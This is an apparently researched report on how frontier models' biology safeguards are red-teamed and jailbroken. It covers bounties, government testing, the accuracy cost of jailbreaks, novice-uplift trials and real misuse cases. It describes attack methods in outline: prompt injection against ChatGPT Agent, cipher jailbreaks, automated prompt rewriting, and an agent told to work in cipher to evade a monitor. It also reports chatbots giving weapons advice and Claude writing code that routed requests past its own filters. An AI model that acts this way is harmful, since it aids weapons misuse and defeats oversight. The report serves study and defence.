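Five questions are easier to pass than ten if all the questions are equally hard. A prompt with an independent 90% chance of success on each question would succeed on all ten 35% of the time and on all five 59% of the time. OpenAI keeps the questions secret, so outsiders can't compare their difficulty, and the newer ones may well be harder.

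Every entrant signs a non-disclosure agreement, which in the first three rounds covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. When OpenAI doubled the prize, it did not mention whether anyone had won an earlier round. The company may have wanted to attract stronger attackers because nobody had won, or to find more vulnerabilities of the same kind because somebody had. Outsiders can't tell which, although the two possibilities imply very different things about the safeguards.

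### What government testers get to see

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what each did that summer.

UK AISI began attacking the biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025, before either product had launched. OpenAI gave its testers much more than a customer gets:

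- Prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public.
- Versions of the model with some of its own guardrails removed, which let testers study the filters separately.
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse.
- The reasoning of the monitor models, which helps a tester see why an attack failed.
- Settings that switched off particular safeguards, along with the system that bans accounts.

The testers then looked for universal jailbreaks in rounds. They attacked a prototype and reported what worked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration to follow up on a finding.

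UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. One group of faults let harmful material enter or leave the product without passing through moderation. A benchmark that sends questions to the model's API could easily miss such faults. OpenAI also kept the institute's universal jailbreaks and measured its monitors against them, though the new attacks in each round were a more demanding test.

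OpenAI launched GPT-5 before this process was finished. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on August 7, reported that one of UK AISI's jailbreaks evaded every layer of safeguards and that the company was still fixing the vulnerability. Several others got past the model's refusals without making its answers worse, but the output monitor flagged those answers.

OpenAI argues that anyone developing the full bypass outside the test would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account. According to OpenAI, UK AISI took a similar view of the universal attacks it found late in the process. Flags and bans are a real obstacle to whoever develops an attack, but they do less to stop someone who receives a finished one, because the developer has already made the failed attempts that trigger flags.

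CAISI's best-documented work from that summer concerned a different danger, the hijacking of AI agents. It found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with an indirect prompt injection, and the attack worked about half the time. The attacker could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI also evaluated GPT-5's safeguards before release, but the findings OpenAI describes in the system card are UK AISI's.

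Some outside tests before release don't test safeguards. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio examined the model with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. This shows how much a successful jailbreak might expose, but not how hard it would be to find one.

### How long an expert needs

UK AISI estimates how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, uses the term for a method that reliably gets accurate, harmful information from a model across the many exchanges a harmful project would need. He contrasts this with a model saying something toxic once.

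Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, so both figures probably describe the same two models.

The time also depends on the subject. Davies put it at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and he found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. His team has broken every system it has tested. Models' scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He therefore attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards rather than smarter models, which fits FAR.AI's explanation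 for the gap between companies on its leaderboard.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that Davies's team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team was seeking hacking advice, so this newer figure doesn't show whether the five hours for biology has gone up or down.

These times are much shorter than the 1,736 hours that Anthropic's paid attackers spent on its newest filters without finding a universal jailbreak, but the systems, definitions and attackers differ. UK AISI employs specialists who have done this work for two years, sometimes with access to the developer's own documents. The times may also leave out a lot of effort, because a few hours of an expert's time can involve a great deal of computing and tools that took much longer to build. The Star describes the team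 using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model, which the journalists agreed not to name, until its safeguards failed.

The figures are most useful for comparing models attacked by the same team. They are a poor estimate of how long an attacker outside the team would need, because that person would have worse tools and could lose their account, but could also keep trying for months.

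### Four groups attack GPT-5

GPT-5 shows how much the choice of testers matters, because OpenAI reported results from several groups that attacked its biology safeguards.

| Testers | Access | Effort | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 contractors with biology PhDs | API | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 possible jailbreaks, three with practically useful information |
| Participants on Gray Swan's platform | Model with blocking active | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports |
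| FAR.AI | API | 80 hours in one week | A possible route past the monitoring, with much worse answers |
| UK AISI | Prototypes, internal policy and monitors' reasoning | Repeated rounds from May 2025 | One jailbreak past every layer |

The contractors knew biology, and half of them had substantial experience of attacking OpenAI's models. They shared discoveries in a group chat. Even so, OpenAI says its output monitor would have blocked all three of their useful results. UK AISI also had biologists, but it added specialists in attacking AI systems and inside knowledge of the defences. OpenAI didn't test those factors separately, so the comparison can't show which one explains the different results.

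The 277 reports from Gray Swan's platform fell into six groups of similar attacks. OpenAI reviewed ten from each group and found that the monitor would have stopped 58 of the 60. It judged that the other two had received their scores because of a grading error. Finding no genuine escapes in 58 cases is a good result, but by the rule of three, the escape rate could still be up to about 5%, or 14 of the 277. Even that estimate is rough, because OpenAI took ten reports from each group regardless of its size.

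FAR.AI and OpenAI describe FAR.AI's test differently. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit found several partial vulnerabilities and a "potential" end-to-end attack that got past the monitoring system but substantially lowered the quality of the answers. One general-purpose technique defeated some layers of safeguards and could extract some information, but using it would have alerted the people who enforce OpenAI's policies. OpenAI concluded that FAR.AI had found no complete jailbreak that produced high-quality answers.

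FAR.AI claims in its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), that its team "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI mitigated this vulnerability before release. The newsletter doesn't mention any loss of quality. OpenAI wrote only that it was acting on some of the vulnerabilities and would strengthen the system after deployment.

Both accounts can be true, because account bans aren't real-time safeguards and a complete bypass may still produce poor answers. But readers of the system card would probably think GPT-5's safeguards had worked, and readers of the newsletter would probably think they had failed. Each organisation had a reason for its emphasis, since OpenAI was launching a product and FAR.AI was asking for donations towards red-teaming and CBRN defences. FAR.AI agreed that the new safeguards were stronger than those on o3,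 an earlier OpenAI model. It planned to publish more after a disclosure period. Data on the quality of the extracted answers would settle most of the disagreement.

### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

A year later, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that none of them found one that met OpenAI's criteria. The testers used a special API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI calls this grey-box access, because testers see more than a customer but less than the company's own staff.

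To qualify, a jailbreak had to obtain behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the task well. For hacking, OpenAI measured this ability with a benchmark in which models write exploits for known software flaws. It does not give an equivalent measure for biology, or say how many hours the four organisations worked and how they divided that time between subjects. This makes the result hard to interpret for biological weapons. The attack that OpenAI attributed to FAR.AI in 2025 might not have qualified under these rules, because its answers were degraded.

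SecureBio tested Astra's biology safeguards differently, by sending the model a mix of harmless requests and requests it thought a safe system should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of the latter, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99%. The test measures which requests the safeguards refuse, and a model could do well on it and still have a universal jailbreak. The 17% of requests that got through are also hard to judge, because SecureBio had cautioned when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary in how risky they are.

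OpenAI also ran its own tests, using a fixed set of jailbreaks with the filters switched off. On the most severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the attacks and Astra refused 98.2%. Sol, the older model, scored low partly because OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts to beat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them.

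In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model's refusal training was as weak as OpenAI's test suggests, the filters around it must have stopped many of FAR.AI's attacks, although the two tests used different attacks. In that case, OpenAI's improvements to Astra's refusals could matter most when a filter fails.

UK AISI, which got past every layer of safeguards on GPT-5, doesn't appear in OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra. It contributed a time-limited study of whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning, but the card includes no UK AISI result on Astra's biology safeguards. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and says it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

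### What a failed search can rule out

When testers find nothing, the result is only as strong as the effort behind it. The rule of three works for hours as well as attempts, if the chance of success stays about the same from one hour to the next:

*shortest plausible average time to find a jailbreak ≈ hours spent without finding one / 3*

If a team like FAR.AI's had found nothing in its 80 hours, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average time to find a successful attack of less than about 27 hours for attackers with the same skill and access. Anthropic's 1,736 hours, with the same result, would rule out an average below about 580 hours. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Astra's four organisations without knowing how many hours they spent, and the result would apply only to attackers like them.

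A prize attracts more people, but it may not justify much of their time. A specialist who can earn $100 an hour and thinks he has a 10% chance of winning $25,000 would value the prize at $2,500, or 25 hours of work. A $50,000 prize would justify 50 hours. OpenAI's contractors needed about 127 hours for each practically useful result on GPT-5, and the monitor would have blocked even those. An attacker who wanted a weapon would have reasons besides the prize to keep going.

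OpenAI's entry rules further limit who can take part. Some of the people who beat Anthropic's open challenge might have been rejected by OpenAI, which asks applicants for a track record. The non-disclosure agreement probably deters others, especially academics, who would spend weeks on work they could never publish. OpenAI's announcements don't include the number of applicants, so it is unclear how many people the agreement deters.

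### Why developers keep results private

On its bounty pages, OpenAI gives no reason for the non-disclosure agreement, but it does explain its secrecy about safeguards more generally. It publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report because some details could help attackers. It also keeps private the weapons scenarios it uses to test its defences, because they might be hazardous themselves, though it has shown them to selected outside experts for comment.

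Withholding a working attack makes sense because it gives the developer time to fix the flaw. The case for withholding the answers it produced is even stronger, because a winning entry in a biology bounty would contain the hazardous information the safeguards are meant to block.

Those reasons are much weaker when it comes to withholding how many people took part, how long they worked and whether anyone won. Once a company has fixed a flaw, it should have less reason to worry that announcing a win will encourage other attackers to look for the same one. Anthropic published all three for its 2025 tests, along with the general classes of attack that succeeded, and kept using its filters.

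Developers sometimes publish unflattering results when the choice is theirs. OpenAI disclosed in its system card that UK AISI had beaten every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. But the company also decided how much to say about FAR.AI's attack, and its announcements of four rounds of biology bounties included no results. A narrower confidentiality agreement could cover the prompts and answers while leaving entrants free to report their hours and whether they succeeded.

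## How useful the leaked answers are

Of the 46 possible jailbreaks that OpenAI's contractors found in GPT-5, only three gave practically useful information. Even when a model complies, its answer helps an attacker only if it is specific and correct and lets him do something he couldn't do before.

Most attack success rates measure only compliance and specificity. FAR.AI's human labellers, for example, didn't judge whether answers were correct.

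Suppose a jailbroken model complies with a request for a moonberry cake recipe and gives a specific answer, with 300 grams of flour, 200 grams of raw moonberries and 40 minutes in the oven. Raw moonberries contain an acid that stops the batter from setting, so people who know the fruit boil it first. The cake would stay liquid, but a grader who has never baked with moonberries would give the recipe full marks.

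Even a correct answer might make no difference, because the user might have found the same information in a library or might lack the practical skill to use it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do with a model than with other resources, usually the internet.

### The jailbreak tax

It is hard to measure whether jailbroken answers about weapons are correct, because the grader needs specialist knowledge and often has no unguarded version of the model to compare with. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions. They made open Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then attacked them with eight known jailbreaks. They already knew the right answers and how often each model gave them before they made it refuse.

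They called the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

*jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy*

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answers, which keeps the jailbreak tax separate from the attack success rate. Multiplying jailbroken accuracy by the attack success rate gives how often an attacker gets a correct answer. If an attack gets answers to half the questions, and 60% of those answers are correct, the attacker gets correct answers to 30% of the questions.

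Attacks that get a model to answer can also make its answers less accurate, in the worst case reducing its accuracy in mathematics by 92%. The mid-sized Llama model normally solved 93.9% of primary-school problems. One attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, reduced that score by 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks barely affected accuracy, including one that fills the context window with examples of compliance. Attacks that succeeded about equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a high success rate doesn't show that the answers are useful.

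Accuracy returned to normal when the researchers simply overrode the instruction to refuse, so the refusal training hadn't damaged the models' knowledge. The particular attack had caused the loss in accuracy.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested a commercial model's own safeguards by rewriting school mathematics problems so they seemed to be about crime. The correct answer to one problem, on how much more cargo one worker earned than another, was 20 kilograms. When the researchers changed the cargo to contraband, the model refused to answer. After a jailbreak, it wrote out detailed working but made a mistake partway through and answered 7. Some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of these problems, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

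### More capable models lose less

The largest Llama model paid about as much tax as the smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found a different pattern in newer Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers. For each one, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker might. Their formula for the loss is:

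*relative loss = 1 − (accuracy when jailbroken / normal accuracy)*

Claude Haiku 4.5 normally scored 64.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, but averaged 39.1% under the jailbreaks, a relative drop of 39.5%. Across all five benchmarks, its relative drop averaged 33.1%, compared with 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal and jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, normal and jailbroken | Loss |
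|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 47.9%, 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA work) | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 24.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 5.5% |

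Most of Opus's average loss comes from CloningScenarios, and without that benchmark the average would be about 3.5%. Even on CloningScenarios, the jailbroken Opus got more questions right than Haiku did with no jailbreak. It also beat the normal score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model only months older, on all five benchmarks. For an attacker, the loss was therefore no worse than having to use a slightly older model without restrictions.

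The multiple-choice format understates the loss in accuracy, because a model can still guess when it can't understand a question. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing alone would score about 25%. Subtracting 25 points from each score raises Haiku's loss on that benchmark from 39.5% to 64%, and Opus's from 5.5% to about 8%. Guessing doesn't explain the gap between the two models, since the gap widens after this correction.

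The choice of attacks may help explain why the two studies disagree about larger models. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks use ciphers, and weaker models often fail on these because they can't decode the question. None of the eight attacks on Llama used a cipher, though one translated the questions. The Llama models also came from a single generation, while the Claude models differed in age as well as size.

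Jailbreaks impaired reasoning more than recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needs by comparing a model's accuracy when it reasons first with its accuracy when it answers at once. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks caused a relative loss in accuracy of 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, but five benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern. Perhaps a complicated jailbreak leaves the model less capacity for the problem, though the researchers didn't test this.

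Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer projects. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks, which it had to complete by searching the web and delegating work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, to about 35%, although the reduction ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the attack.

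The 40% could be too high or too low. The researchers told the agent to do all its work in cipher so that a monitor couldn't read it, but it kept slipping into plain text, and a real monitor would probably have stopped it. But the researchers also adapted attacks designed for single questions, and an attacker who designed one for agents might lose less.

An average over 28 jailbreaks also includes many that no longer work. Most of them can't get past Anthropic's current filters, so an attacker would be blocked before any loss of accuracy mattered. Among those that can, one elaborate cipher evaded the filters on 52–92% of harmful test prompts, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The automated attack mentioned earlier evaded them on 92–100% and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on the jailbreak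 tax when they argue that a model is safe to release.

### What a specialist made of leaked answers

All of these measurements use harmless questions, so they are useful only if the results carry over to harmful ones. A more direct check is to have a specialist read the leaked answers. After the test of one template on 23 models, a biologist at SecureBio reviewed some of the harmful biology answers from Gemini and Grok. The biologist found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed, but the models had given extensive, actionable detail on topics with an especially high risk of misuse.

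One person's reading of a selection of answers suggests that the automated grader wasn't just giving high scores to confident nonsense, but that a perfect score didn't mean the instructions would work. Such a reading isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

Flaws in the leaked answers matter less to experts than to beginners. A virologist might spot a missing step and fill it in from memory, but a beginner would follow the instructions as written and not know why they had failed.

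### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners do hands-on biology. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out methods and choose materials themselves.

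The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The models ran without safety filters, so the AI group was roughly in the position of an attacker with a reliable jailbreak that doesn't make the model's answers worse.

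Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

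Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

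The result surprised forecasters, who had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, says that several people revised their estimates of the risk somewhat downwards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak. Even the top of the 2025 estimate's range is well below fivefold.

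Wrong answers were a large part of the problem. For the DNA task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner than the internet group but got them right about as often. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

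Developers can make models more accurate, so that explanation is less reassuring than a lack of manual skill among beginners would be. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes a reanalysis of the participants' conversations that SecureBio and the research institute RAND published in November 2026. The reanalysis confirmed that the models had often given wrong advice. A 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. The reanalysis compares advice, so it can't show whether beginners would have finished the tasks with the newer model.

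No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the 2025 trial ended, and they did most of their work with older models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models change during trials this long. METR estimates that such a trial costs $1.9 million and takes a team of four more than a year, and suggests running trials about twice a year.

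The trial could also underestimate what the 2025 models made possible. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have diagnosed a problem from a photograph. A determined attacker would have more than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better. But the attacker would also have to find a laboratory, buy the materials without attracting attention and carry out the whole project, and the researchers had made these steps easier or left them out.

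### Whether public information is harmless

In April 2026, biosecurity experts told the New York Times about worrying answers chatbots had given them. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged that risks remain.

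A jailbreak adds little if the model only repeats what a search engine would have found. The laboratory trial gives this argument some support, because the internet group, which had only public sources, did about as well as the group with AI.

The usual reply is that beginners struggle to choose among public sources, notice mistakes and know what to do next. A library might hold one cake recipe that works and 50 that fail, and someone who has never baked can't tell which is which. Even the right recipe won't tell him why his own cake sank. According to Hindustan Times, textbooks alone can't teach the essential skill of working out why a delicate experiment failed.

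In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much larger uplift when people worked only at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written biology questions, and 47 with science and programming skills did longer computing tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

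On a test of virology troubleshooting, beginners using language models scored 27.7%, beginners with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts without AI scored 22.2%. Both groups of beginners could search the internet, so access to public information can't explain the gap between them. The comparison with experts isn't quite fair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the beginners had ample time.

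The advantage disappeared in one long virology task, where Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper. The group with models scored 53.4% and the group without scored 58.2%. The researchers think this happened because participants no longer had to find the right source. The result is weak evidence, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help.

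Some evidence also supports the point about correcting mistakes. Signs of major error correction were 37 percentage points more common in answers written with AI, while the amount of independent research hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues infer that correction may explain the improvement better than information gathering does. But only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, compared with 35% for explanations and 25% for finding information.

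A beginner who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but a wrong answer can waste weeks of his time. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that plausible but misleading answers might deter attackers better than refusals. The jailbreak tax already has this effect by accident. Deliberately misleading people would be hard to justify when hazardous requests are rare, because most of those flagged by a filter and then misled would be honest researchers.

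People who get better advice still have to develop the skill to carry it out in a laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher, but about 94% of all participants didn't complete the core tasks.

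The argument that the information is already public is weakest for people with training. They can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out the work, so they could benefit from advice that beginners can't use. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully viable. The participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and METR, in its account of the beginners' trial, describes laboratory studies of experts as much harder to run.

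The argument also weakens as models improve. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some biological tasks, and a model that does so may give advice that no public source contains.

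## Reports from real use

Reports from public use usually start when someone notices a worrying answer or a worrying user and decides to tell people, whereas researchers running trials and benchmarks choose their questions before they see any answers. In 2026, two newspapers, a security company and a developer each produced such a report about biological weapons.

### Scientists who questioned chatbots

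*A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (Dance, New York Times, April 2026) describes conversations that biosecurity scientists had with leading chatbots. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared several of his. In them, ChatGPT explained a way to spread a biological agent over an American city, Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries, and Claude gave a recipe for a new toxin. Esvelt thought some others were too dangerous to share.

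David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, had a similar experience in the summer of 2025. SFist reports that a chatbot told him how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and helped plan its release. An AI company had hired him to test the chatbot before launch, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article. His exchange therefore doesn't show that the public version would have given the same answer.

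It isn't clear that any of the scientists needed a jailbreak. They know which questions matter in their field, and an expert who asks for one missing piece of information at a time may never send a prompt that looks like an attack.

The same scientists asked the questions and judged the answers. They are well qualified to recognise nonsense, but they could not realistically test the advice by building a weapon. The companies replied that the information was already public. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* adds that the experts considered a major biological attack unlikely but worried that chatbots could make one easier for people with scientific training or malicious intent.

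Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he knows the systems well. He has also warned about synthetic biology for years, and someone with that history is more likely to look for alarming answers, though this doesn't make the transcripts any less real.

### What ChatGPT's users asked for

The Wall Street Journal reported on July 25 that hundreds of ordinary users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

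According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the model's release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn.

Some users received step-by-step guides. Many may simply have asked, since The Decoder's account of the requests and answers mentions no special technique. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, says users can bypass the refusal rules. That summary is AI-generated and doesn't say how many of the users did so.

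Retellings also differ on how good the guides were. CybersecAsia calls them workable, and the OECD entry calls them accurate. The Decoder reports OpenAI employees' narrower judgement that even high-school biology students could follow them. Beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial found that instructions can be easy to follow and still be wrong.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, and CybersecAsia asks whether it should have. OpenAI's policy lets it refer the most serious cases to the police. A question about poison can come from a novelist or a worried parent, so reporting everyone who asks would expose many harmless people to investigation. But a suspension alone does little to stop a serious attacker, who can open an account with another company.

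### The Kimi jailbreak

In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used a jailbreak to get past the refusals of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations, made recommendations and suggested further ideas.

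Mindgard notified Moonshot on July 27, and the BBC reported the finding on September 29. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. It also said it welcomed outside testing.

Mindgard showed that the models' refusals could fail, but not that the models gave useful help, because nobody checked whether their answers about weapons would work. The company separately warned that a jailbroken K2.6 could potentially let an attacker run code on the computing resources connected to the model and reach the internet from there.

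In the test of one template on 23 models, K3 gave no fully harmful answers with reasoning on. A different attack apparently did better in the K3 Swarm result, although the two tests may have used different versions or settings.

Kimi is an open-weight model, so a fix to Moonshot's own service would not change the copies people have already downloaded. Experts told the BBC that governments should also identify and prosecute people who deliberately misuse AI systems.

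### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concern biology. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons.

The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Common Dreams, quoting NBC News, reports that in every case the company suspected that the users had links to a government or military in a country it had banned, had deliberately concealed their identity and location, or both.

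| Research | What the user wanted from Claude | What the biology safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Help with a grant application | Blocked every exchange tied to the request |
| Bird flu in mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the work to weak models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A complete grant application | Let it through |
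| Animal venoms | A catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new molecules | Let most of it through |
| Bacterial and other toxins | Computational redesign and progress reports | Let most of it through |

The chikungunya case came to light because the biology filter blocked a request in May 2026. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, here to help the virus spread and evade immunity. It presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. Anthropic's staff investigated further because of that combination.

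An unofficial platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. It disguised where the traffic came from and used a service that kept no record of the content. Its developers knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform then began routing biology questions to more permissive models before they reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described the job as reducing over-refusal. Although the filter had worked on the original request, the chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

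The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 about how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. The researcher used only these models because Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger ones. Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical, but it included designing studies and deciding which experiments to prioritise, which are closer to scientific work. The restriction probably made the help less useful, since Haiku 4.5 was much worse than Opus 4.6 at virology troubleshooting in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

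In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. Knowing what that gene does could also help someone make a virus more dangerous, but the request looked like legitimate science and the filter allowed it. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and investigators traced its logins to proxy servers that a banned network of accounts had also used.

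The two toxin projects had largely medical aims, such as developing new painkillers and antidepressants. But the venom catalogue also covered molecules that act on biological targets involved in paralysis, and some of the resulting compounds would derive from toxins under export control. The other researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and several viral proteins vague in quarterly reports to a national research programme. Anthropic says its filter let most of this work through by design. It built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions.

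The users in these cases mostly evaded safeguards by hiding who and where they were, then asking for things that a legitimate scientist might also want. Little of the evasion involved unusual text, and a better defence against role-play or ciphers would have made no difference to the orthopoxvirus application.

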